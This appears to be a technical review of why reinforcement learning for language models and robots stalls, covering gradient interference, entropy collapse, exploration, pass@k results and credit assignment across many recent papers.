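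A shortage of correct answers does not seem to explain why the model fails to learn some problems. Chen and colleagues made sure that every group of eight answers contained exactly one correct one, reusing earlier answers where necessary, and the model still improved only on the learnable problems. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 answers to each, didn't help much either.

Updates suppressed by the algorithm did not seem to be the cause either. Clipping affected all kinds of problems about equally, and neither loosening it nor removing the penalty for moving away from the original model made a difference. Even supervised training on a larger model's correct answers failed. When the researchers added easier subproblems, the model learned those without getting much better at the original problems.

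The unlearnable problems did differ in their gradients. Chen and colleagues averaged the gradients of the model's correct answers to each problem, then compared these averages across problems. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the easy problems had gradients very similar to one another, with cosine similarities above 0.7. The unlearnable problems had gradients with low similarity to those of all other problems, including other unlearnable ones.

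The reasoning behind the correct answers was also worse. In one example, the model made several serious mistakes in a volume calculation but still got the right number. Reinforcing an answer like this probably teaches the model little it can reuse.

Mid-training, an extra stage of training on text before reinforcement learning, may help. Two versions of a Llama model mid-trained on 20 billion tokens had higher gradient similarity on difficult problems than the version without mid-training. This suggests that reinforcement learning would work better on those problems, but doesn't guarantee it.

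These results resemble ray interference because the model improves at problems it already solves fairly well and makes less progress on others. With longer training, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while validation performance fell, as if the new skill were displacing older ones.

Ray interference requires other skills to harm the learning of a weak skill, whereas low gradient similarity only means that they help it little. Supervised learning removed the plateaus in the two-light example, and training on the weak skill alone would remove the competition between skills, but neither made the unlearnable problems learnable. Most of those problems therefore probably need another explanation, such as the poor internal representations that Chen and colleagues propose.

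### What gradient cosine can miss

The cosine alone doesn't determine whether one skill harms another. Writing $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the two gradients, the first skill changes at the rate

$$\dot J_1=\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\rho\,\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert$$

The first skill gets worse when $\lVert g_1\rVert<-\rho\,\lVert g_2\rVert$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two gradients. The second gradient has to be more than twice as long as the first if the cosine is −0.5, and more than 100 times as long if it is −0.01. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks have much larger gradients than others without gaining more from training.

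Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning causes little interference between broad tasks. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, science, logic and coding. The parameter changes from different tasks had an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001 with reinforcement learning, while the magnitude was typically 0.1 or more with supervised learning. Training on the tasks in sequence improved average performance by 24.9% with reinforcement learning but reduced it by 23.1% with supervised learning. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning causes less conflict, because its updates shrink as the advantages approach zero.

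The two-light example trained both skills together, and there supervised learning was the method that avoided plateaus, which looks like the reverse of this. When Zhu and colleagues mixed their four tasks, supervised learning improved all of them, while reinforcement learning gained only 12.6%, about half as much as when it learned the tasks in sequence. They suggest unequal gradients as a possible reason. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) likewise reports that training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a mixture of four domains gave worse results than separate training.

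Training on one skill can also damage another when the cosine between their gradients is near zero. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score fell from 66.49 after the maths stage to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 at the end. When they trained on all four domains together, the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero. The gradients consistently opposed each other in some parts of the network and aligned in others, a difference that the cosine for the whole network did not show.

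The cosine also describes only the immediate effect of a very small step. If later training moves the parameters by $\delta$, the loss on the earlier skill changes by approximately

$$g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of that loss and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. After the model has learned a skill well, $g$ is close to zero and its direction is of little use, but a move in a sharply curved direction can still damage the skill. But the damage can be easy to repair. A short return to maths training brought the score back to 66.04.

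### Rewards that sum several terms

Complicated reward functions are also sums, and the expected return is the sum of the expected returns from each term. The terms' gradients therefore add up and can oppose each other. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) also compare this to learning several tasks in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. The theory of ray interference doesn't automatically apply to reward terms, because its components are different contexts, whereas reward terms score the same actions in the same context.

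The car in the earlier example could learn to handle both lights perfectly, but it may not be possible to satisfy every reward term at once. A robot can't run as fast as possible while using as little energy as possible. If its performance levels off between these two goals, it may already have found the best compromise for the chosen weights. In that case, a larger network would not help, and removing the energy term would make the robot faster only by using energy the designer wanted to save.

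Ray interference also requires a component from which the agent learns almost nothing while it is bad at it. A bonus for reaching a destination fits this description, but an energy penalty does not, because it gives feedback at every step. The theory is therefore most plausible for a reward that combines a term the agent can easily earn with one it rarely earns. The driving agent that sat through green lights to collect speed points may be an example.

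Munn and colleagues tested for conflict between terms in simulated robots. They modified PPO to calculate a separate gradient for each term. When two gradients oppose each other, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

When a reward term for the main task conflicts with one for smooth or efficient movement, the method changes only the movement term's gradient. Across 13 tasks, it outperformed ordinary PPO by an average of 4.6%, with larger gains where the gradients conflicted more (rank correlation 0.736). With more goals, ordinary PPO tended to optimise a single term. For example, a humanoid robot learned to run, but not with the long, low strides that other terms rewarded.

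This is good evidence that reward terms can interfere. But the method also gives some terms priority over others, so part of the gain may come from changing what the robot optimises. The results don't show whether ordinary PPO was permanently stuck or would eventually have learned the other terms, as ray interference predicts.

With GRPO, one reward term can dominate another before the algorithm calculates any gradients. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that summing several rewards biases the advantages towards the reward with the highest variance. If one term's scores vary ten times as much as another's, that term has about ten times the influence, even if the designer considers both equally important.

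Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can also give an answer that meets two goals the same advantage as one that meets only one. In an example from *GDPO* (2026) with two right-or-wrong rewards and two answers per question, total rewards of 0 and 2 lead to the same advantages as 0 and 1. Both papers instead normalise each reward separately, which keeps all the terms and changes only how the algorithm combines them.

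## Exploration that never finds better behaviour

A policy gradient method can reinforce only behaviour that the policy produces. If an agent stops trying alternatives too early, it keeps refining what it already does, even when much better behaviour exists. This can happen to an agent learning a single skill, with no interference from other skills.

### How a policy stops trying alternatives

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. In a given situation it is

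$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

A policy choosing between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 0.69, one with a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.056, and one that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero. For language models, researchers usually average the entropy over all the tokens the model generates.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, work out when training lowers entropy. For a tabular softmax policy, a small policy gradient step of size $\eta$ changes it by about

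$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\ln\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\bigr)$$

Entropy falls when the actions the policy already favours also have the highest advantages. Suppose a policy picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%. Rewarding the common action makes the policy more lopsided, which lowers its entropy. Rewarding the rare action raises entropy until the two are equally likely. A capable starting model mostly favours good answers, so its entropy mostly falls.

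This is harmless if the favoured action is the best one, but in Mei and colleagues' three-action example, the policy stalled on the second-best action even with exact gradients. An agent that learns from samples may go a long time without trying the best action.

Exploration can fail to find better behaviour even when the reward is dense. For example, a robot that earns points at every step for moving forward might learn to shuffle along on its knees. Its first attempts to stand up would make it slower, so the feedback would steer it towards better shuffling.

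The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra term that pays the policy for staying random. Its weight is hard to set, and a bonus that never fades keeps the agent from becoming precise. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, use a hard limit instead. Their robots draw each movement from a normal distribution, and its standard deviation can't fall below

$$\sigma_{\min}=\sigma_0\,(1-g)$$

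where $g$ is the agent's current score as a share of the maximum. A robot at 30% of the maximum has to keep at least 70% of $\sigma_0$. When calculating $g$, they count only the reward for the task itself, because the added hints can pay out without any progress on the task.

On simulated four-legged and humanoid robots, the method generally learned faster than strong baselines and matched or beat their final performance. This is reasonable evidence that the baselines had narrowed their behaviour too early. However, the method needs an estimate of the maximum score, which is often unknown.

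### Entropy and performance in language models

Cui and colleagues trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then drifted towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy happened in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 93%.

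In each run, a curve with two fitted constants related accuracy $R$ to entropy:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b-a$. The slope is $-a\,e^{H}$, so a small drop in entropy raises accuracy 2.7 times as much at $H=1$ as near $H=0$. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted final accuracy 200 steps later with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in maths and 1.9 in coding. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model.

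The fit is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that falling entropy causes the plateau. Accuracy and entropy would also level off together if the model ran out of problems it could learn from. Cui and colleagues point out that other researchers have seen different entropy patterns, so the formula may not be universal.

They also tried to control entropy. An ordinary entropy bonus had little effect at some weights and made entropy explode at others. One weight kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. A tiny fraction of tokens caused most of the collapse. The top 0.02% of tokens by covariance averaged 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. They then tested KL-Cov, a method that penalises large changes on only the highest-covariance tokens. With the same reward function, it raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and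 from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, then returned to about that level and stayed there, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising. Without the bonus, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off at a lower score.

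Cui and colleagues' formula covers only runs without entropy control, so this result doesn't contradict the fit. But it means the predicted ceiling can be avoided, and it supports their broader claim that entropy collapse can cause a plateau.

Entropy was a poor predictor of performance, however. Jin and colleagues found that lower entropy was strongly associated with higher accuracy on a coding benchmark (a correlation of −0.89), but not on AIME 2024 (0.42) or another maths benchmark (0.09).

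One reason may be that token entropy doesn't measure how many different solutions a model tries. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after long reinforcement learning. After training, the model's wording varied more (average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52), but its final answers varied less (their entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66). A bonus for uncertain tokens, such as the one in *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), therefore doesn't guarantee a wider search for solutions.

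### Whether training goes beyond the base model

If a language model learns only from its own answers, reinforcement learning might do no more than make it better at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

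The invented example below shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64.

| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at $k=128$. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

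With enough attempts, a model might reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest grade-school math problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The check was small, but it suggests that lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the result on these problems.

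They also made the trained model's output more random to match the base model's entropy. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so entropy collapse was apparently only part of the problem.

A team at NVIDIA replied that such runs were too short and covered subjects the base models already knew well. Its method, ProRL, trains for thousands of steps on a wide mix of tasks and uses several techniques to keep the model exploring. The team reported that this expanded what the model could solve.

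Wu and colleagues, who include several members of that team, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. The balance of gains and losses varied considerably between tasks.

| Task | Attempts ($k$) | Base model, pass@1 | Base model, pass@k | ProRL, pass@1 | ProRL, pass@k |
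|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 20 nodes | 4,096 | 0% | 90% | 88% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 16,384 | 2% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 4% | 40% | 28% | 30% |

Both sides can claim support from the graph-colouring row. The base model could already solve most of these problems, but it needed thousands of attempts to do what the trained model did in one, which is close to a new ability for anyone using the model. On Boxnet, the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest $k$, though Wu and colleagues think part of the gain came from learning the required answer format.

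Long training can therefore add some solutions, but in these models it removed more than it added. The evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained with 2025 methods, so it doesn't establish a general limit on reinforcement learning.

### Getting a first success

Some tasks are nearly impossible to solve by chance. If a lock needs 20 correct choices between two buttons, an agent that presses at random opens it about once in a million attempts, so a reward for opening it gives almost no signal.

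Novelty bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. A common version adds $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ to the reward, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to situation $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. Counting works poorly when situations almost never repeat exactly, as with camera images. Other methods train a network to predict what happens next and reward the agent when the prediction is wrong.

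Yan and colleagues note in their review that such bonuses work well in mazes and navigation with sparse rewards, but their value for complex robot control is unclear. A bonus also adds a term that the designer has to balance against the real reward, so an agent stuck for lack of exploration may need a more complicated reward for a while.

Taking more samples per prompt makes groups with no correct answer less common without changing the reward function. It also protects rare correct answers, because an update that raises the probability of sampled answers can lower the probability of correct answers that weren't sampled. An answer with a 1% probability is missing from 85% of groups of 16 samples, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512.

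Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tried this on a ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps.

| Continued training | Hours | Maths | Code | Logic puzzles and similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 samples per prompt | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 samples per prompt | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 samples per prompt | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

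Runs with larger groups got past the plateau, but only by one or two points. They also used a higher learning rate and fewer prompts per step, so group size may not explain the whole gain. Some tasks improved with neither setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that 512 samples may still be too few for the hardest problems.

Hints make success more likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) put two worked examples before half the prompts at the start of training, then steadily reduced that share to zero, so that by the end the model had to solve every problem unaided. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 75.7% accuracy at sorting words alphabetically, compared with 53.3% under ordinary GRPO.

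They also tested the method on Q, a programming language that is rare in training data. Both runs gave partial credit for each test a program passed, plus a bonus for passing them all.

| Training | Valid Q code | Tests passed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 89.1% | 27.3% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with worked examples | 80.9% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

Partial credit gave the first model something to learn from, but the model mostly learned to write valid code that failed some of the tests. The worked examples helped it find complete solutions. But the examples have to suit the task. With a different algorithm, they reduced accuracy on matrix puzzles from 8.7% to 1.7%.

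A stronger hint is the answer itself. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a copy of the model the correct answer, and the copy writes reasoning that leads to it. The copy then predicts each next token with that reasoning as context, and the model is trained to match those predictions without the hint.

After ten hours of training on chemistry questions, the model scored 82.9%, compared with 73.9% for GRPO. But a version that used only the model's own unaided successes scored 81.4%, so most of the gain on chemistry came from the token-by-token training rather than the hint.

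Hints are probably most useful when a model very rarely succeeds without them. *POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration* (2026), a set of notes on a paper by Qu and colleagues, reports that standard exploration bonuses did not help with the maths problems that their model had failed 128 times.

### Sudden rises after long stalls

A model can fail repeatedly on a problem it is able to solve. With a 1% chance of success on each attempt, it fails 128 times in a row 28% of the time. If training continues, a few lucky successes can start a rapid climb like that in the one-question example.

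In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained language models on types of coding problem that the starting model had never solved. Reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly as the models reached almost perfect accuracy. Their methods included a warm-up stage with a denser reward, which may have made the first complete solutions likely enough to find.

Waiting for such a rise is a gamble, because a run that will never improve looks the same until the rise begins.

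### Plateaus that exploration does not explain

If poor exploration causes a plateau, the stalled agent should be trying too narrow a range of behaviour. Getting it to try better behaviour, or showing it examples, should restart learning without changing the reward. KL-Cov and the worked examples fit this prediction, but other plateaus do not.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested it directly. They trained Qwen and Llama models with very few problems, with wrong answer labels, or with rewards based on the model's own confidence or majority answer. They recorded the saturation step, the step at which the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum. The table shows the results of training on eight maths problems.

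| Model | Saturation step | Gain by then on MATH-500, a set of test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

All three models improved little on the test problems after saturation. The Llama model mastered its training problems fastest but improved least on new ones. Some of this difference may be because Llama had already learned to follow instructions before this training, while the Qwen models had more to gain from learning the answer format.

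Rahman and colleagues had another language model group the answers by their reasoning, and found that Llama's were more varied than Qwen's, whereas the exploration account implies they should have been less varied. But Llama's reasoning was often unfaithful, meaning that it reached the correct answer through steps that didn't support it. This suggests memorisation. When the researchers counted only answers with faithful reasoning, Llama's were no longer more varied than Qwen's.

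To test whether better reasoning would help, they trained an untuned Llama model on 43,500 maths problems before reinforcement learning. One version learned from full reasoning traces and another from final solutions only. Unlike the solutions alone, the traces made the model's reasoning more faithful, delayed saturation and improved its results on new problems when training data was scarce. Also training the model on 52 billion tokens of maths text increased the benefits of the traces.

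These results support the view that good reasoning matters, although the model may have learned other useful things from the traces too. They don't rule out every explanation based on exploration, since Llama may have explored too few sound lines of reasoning. But the plateau was in how well its training carried over to new problems. Its training reward was already close to the maximum, so finding more ways to earn that reward could hardly raise it further.

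Other stalls have causes that more varied sampling wouldn't fix. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps after the researchers raised its answer limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then levelled off again. The shorter limit had ruled out long solutions, no matter how often the model attempted them.

Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems are a clearer exception, because the model had correct answers to learn from and still didn't improve. Poor exploration is also unlikely to be the cause of a plateau when an agent's best past episodes are much better than its current performance, since the agent has already found better behaviour and failed to learn it.

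## Credit assignment over long sequences of actions

An agent that completes an excellent episode by chance still has to work out which of its actions made the episode excellent. A self-driving car makes 3,000 decisions in a five-minute drive. If it receives a reward only for arriving, that reward doesn't show which decisions mattered. Policy gradient methods handle this crudely, by making every action in a good episode more likely and averaging over many episodes to cancel the errors in credit.

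### How irrelevant actions add noise

Suppose an agent presses a left or right button at each of $T$ steps. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ of pressing right, which is the same at every step. The agent gets 1 point at the end if it pressed right at one particular step, and 0 otherwise.

The expected reward is $p$, so the true gradient is $p(1-p)$, as in the one-question example. At $p=0.5$ it is 0.25, however long the episode. But the agent has to estimate it from samples. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, uses

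$$\hat g=R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t-p)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $a_t$ is 1 for right and 0 for left. The press that matters contributes 0.25 on average. Each of the others contributes nothing on average, but in a successful episode it adds or subtracts 0.5 at random. At $p=0.5$, the variance of the estimate is $(2T-1)/16$.

With one step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the same size as the gradient. With 100 steps, the standard deviation is 3.5, or 14 times the gradient, and the agent has to average 199 episodes to bring it back to 0.25.

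This noise is harmful because all the steps share a parameter. If each step had its own parameter, the irrelevant presses would only disturb parameters that don't affect the reward. In a neural network, most actions share parameters. Larger batches or smaller updates reduce the noise but make training slower or more expensive. Without them, performance can level off once random changes undo progress as fast as the agent makes it.

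### Baselines, value functions and discounting

A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return before an update. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the standard proof that a baseline $b(s)$ adds no bias if it depends only on the situation. The action probabilities always sum to 1, so

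$$\mathbb E[b(s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

In the button example, subtracting the average reward of 0.5 roughly halves the variance, but the variance still grows with episode length.

A value function provides a different baseline for each situation. The algorithm can then judge an action by how much it changed the agent's prospects, using the temporal difference error

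$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ is the discount and $V$ is the value. In the button example, the value is 0.5 until the press that matters, then 1 or 0 from there on. With exact values and no discounting, every irrelevant press gets an advantage of zero and the noise disappears.

| What the algorithm uses | Variance per episode | Episodes needed when $T=100$ |
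|---|---|---|
| The return | $(2T-1)/16$ | 199 |
| The return minus 0.5 | $(T-1)/16$ | 99 |
| Exact values | 0 | 1 |

Learned values are never exact, and their errors introduce bias, because an action that leads to an overrated situation gets too much credit. Generalised advantage estimation, which PPO normally uses, combines the temporal difference errors that follow an action:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

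At $\lambda=0$, the estimate depends heavily on the value network but usually has little noise. At $\lambda=1$, it is the return minus a baseline, so errors in the value network add no bias, but much of the return's noise remains.

Discounting reduces noise by giving an action less credit for rewards that come long after it. This helps only if the important actions come shortly before their rewards. With a baseline and a discount of 0.99, the agent in the 100-step example needs about 43 episodes instead of 99 if only the last press matters, but 317 if only the first does. Discounting also changes which behaviour is best. At 0.99, one point now is worth more than two points 100 steps later, so an agent may keep choosing the smaller reward however long it trains.

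### Equal credit for every token

Standard GRPO corresponds to the middle row of the table because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A token that contains the key idea gets the same credit as a filler token.

Equal credit adds noise to the gradient but no systematic error. Subtracting the group's average, which includes the answer's own reward, shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of $1-1/G$ without changing its direction, though dividing by the standard deviation does change how much each question counts. In tasks with a reward at every step, GRPO also credits actions with rewards that came before them. Those earlier rewards don't depend on the current action, so they make the gradient noisier without changing its average, although Mishra and colleagues describe the effect as a growing bias.

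Individual updates do contain errors, though. *ForkGRPO* (2026) estimates how each segment of an answer changes the chance of success, and finds that about 1–5% of the segments in successful answers lower it. Equal credit reinforces these segments too. In robot tasks with several stages, *Temporal GRPO* (2026) studies groups of attempts that all completed the early stages and differed only later. Training with equal credit made the robot worse at the stages it had already completed.

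Credit assignment is less of a problem when answers begin identically. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that GRPO effectively gives a shared opening the average credit of the answers that contain it, so individual steps receive some credit of their own.

### Ways to give finer credit

One way to value an intermediate step is to restart from it several times. In *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), the model writes nine continuations from each reasoning step, and the share that succeed is the estimate of that step's value. If three of nine continuations succeed when started just before a step and eight of nine when started just after it, the step gets an advantage of 5/9. These estimates are unbiased, but generating the continuations takes a lot of compute.

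Another option is to reward each step. A process reward model is a network that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of that probability as a possible reward. Ten steps that are each 90% likely to be correct then receive a total reward of −1.05, while five receive −0.53, so the reward also favours short solutions. The model being trained may also learn to write steps that only look correct.

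Step rewards can help even when no answer succeeds. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds step scores from a fixed model to GRPO's advantages, which produces an update even if the whole group fails. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) instead rewards actions that are typical of successful episodes, and proves that the best policy for this reward is also best for the original one. (Potential-based shaping, a standard way to add step rewards, has a similar guarantee.)

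An algorithm can also redistribute the credit from the final reward. *DRACO* (2026) keeps GRPO's reward and group comparison but replaces an answer's single advantage with a separate one for each step. A designer can therefore assign credit to individual steps without complicating the reward function.

### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

Kazemnejad and colleagues isolated the effect of better credit assignment by changing only PPO's value estimates. On a set of competition maths problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained this way reached PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model did so in about 36% of the steps and two-thirds of the time. For most of training, PPO's own value network was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps in a solution, even though it seemed well trained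 by the usual measure.

Both models also had higher test accuracy than PPO, both at the end of training and when compared at the same training accuracy. This suggests that better credit assignment did more than speed up learning. But all runs stopped after a fixed number of training episodes, so PPO might have improved further.

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu et al., 2025) estimates values at the boundaries between segments of an answer. The method scored 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. But it also restricts updates to tokens that the model was unsure about, and GRPO with only this restriction added scored 53.6%. Most of the gain therefore didn't require extra rollouts.

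Guo and colleagues also trained a model that writes long answers. On harder maths problems, it scored 11.6 points higher than a model trained with GRPO when answers were limited to about 2,000 tokens, but only 0.8 points higher when the limit was 32,000. The method apparently did more to help the model reach answers in fewer tokens than to help it solve new problems.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gains come simply from generating more attempts. In its method, PROVER, a separate language model compares successes with failures and picks a short series of actions that may have made the difference. The agent then makes eight new attempts from just before those actions and eight from just after. If the attempts from after the actions succeed more often, the actions receive the increase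 in success rate as a bonus. The table shows average scores on household tasks, online shopping and search.

| Method | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with a matching number of extra attempts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Extra attempts alone didn't help, and neither did testing randomly chosen actions, which gave the larger model an average of 59.7. Knowing where to look for important decisions therefore seems to matter. But training lasted only 100 steps, so the results don't show whether PROVER raised the level at which performance plateaus. The reported uncertainty also leaves out variation between training runs, because it comes from repeated evaluations.

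Shi and colleagues provide better evidence on this question, because they report the best accuracy reached after one hour and after ten hours. For Qwen3-8B, the table compares GRPO with the version of their token-by-token training that uses only the model's unaided successes.

| Task | GRPO, 1 hour | Token targets, 1 hour | GRPO, 10 hours | Token targets, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 48.0 | 66.4 | 73.9 | 81.4 |
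| Biology | 30.5 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Physics | 59.5 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Materials science | 70.9 | 67.6 | 76.1 | 74.5 |
| Tool use | 60.9 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 65.7 |

The token targets' average lead shrank from 7.9 points to 1.2. On most tasks they sped up learning but didn't raise the score, though chemistry may be an exception. Token targets also carry more information than a reward does, so this comparison doesn't test credit assignment alone. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that in long runs the instability from finer credit may outweigh its benefits.

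### Rare success and late reward

Sparse rewards combine two difficulties. Spatial sparsity means that few actions earn a high reward, and temporal sparsity means that the reward comes only after a long series of actions. *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the two with a model that can be solved mathematically.

In their model, an agent pursues a target in $D$ dimensions. It chooses $M$ velocities, which together determine its endpoint $x$. Its return is

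$$G=-\frac{\alpha\,\Delta t}{2}\sum_t\lVert u_t\rVert^2+g\,h(x),\qquad h(x)=\Bigl(\tfrac{\kappa}{2\pi}\Bigr)^{D/2}\exp\bigl(-\kappa\lVert x-f\rVert^2/2\bigr)$$

where $u_t$ is a velocity, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $f$ is the target's final position. The first term penalises effort, with weight $\alpha$. The second, with weight $g$, rewards ending near the target, and a larger $\kappa$ makes the rewarded area smaller. The agent learns an average velocity for each step and adds a fixed amount of random variation.

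In the simplest case, the target always ends up in the same place. Far from it, the agent almost never earns the second reward, so its gradient is nearly flat. Suppose the unit of distance is the effective target size, which combines the width of the rewarded area with the agent's random variation. If effort costs little and the agent's average endpoint starts at a large distance $d$ from the target, the learning time is approximately

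$$t_*\approx C\,(2\pi)^{D/2}\,\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

where $C$ depends on the learning rate and the size of the reward. Doubling the distance from 2 to 4 units multiplies this by $e^6/4$, or about 100. The exact solution gives a factor of about 46 if training ends when the remaining error is 0.1.

Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, partly because each dimension adds to the initial distance. If the agent starts one unit off in every dimension, and there are already many dimensions, adding another multiplies the learning time by about four.

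The number of steps $M$ has no such effect. Late reward only adds a second phase, in which the agent, having learned to reach the target, gradually straightens its path to save effort. This phase can be long. If the effort penalty affects the velocities only 1% as strongly as the target does, the path straightens about 100 times more slowly than the endpoint converges. But with such a small penalty, straightening the path adds little reward.

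With better exploration, learning time no longer grows exponentially with distance. It grows with the cube of the distance if the agent varies its endpoint along the line to the target by an amount that matches the remaining distance. Increasing the distance from 2 to 4 units then multiplies learning time by about six instead of 46. An agent that has never found the target wouldn't know which direction to vary, but Vastola and Rajan show that a similar effect can arise without planning. When the target's position varies widely between episodes and the agent sees clues to its position, learning temporarily spreads out the agent's endpoints, so it hits the target more often.

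### Why the model understates the cost of late reward

The model assumes so many episodes and such small updates that all sampling noise averages out. Vastola and Rajan point out that using a value function as a baseline would therefore make no difference. But this noise is the main reason late reward slows learning in the button example. The exact gradient there is 0.25 for every episode length, so with exact gradients the agent would learn equally fast with one step or 100. With sampled gradients and no baseline, it needs 199 times as many episodes with 100 steps as with one for an equally reliable update.

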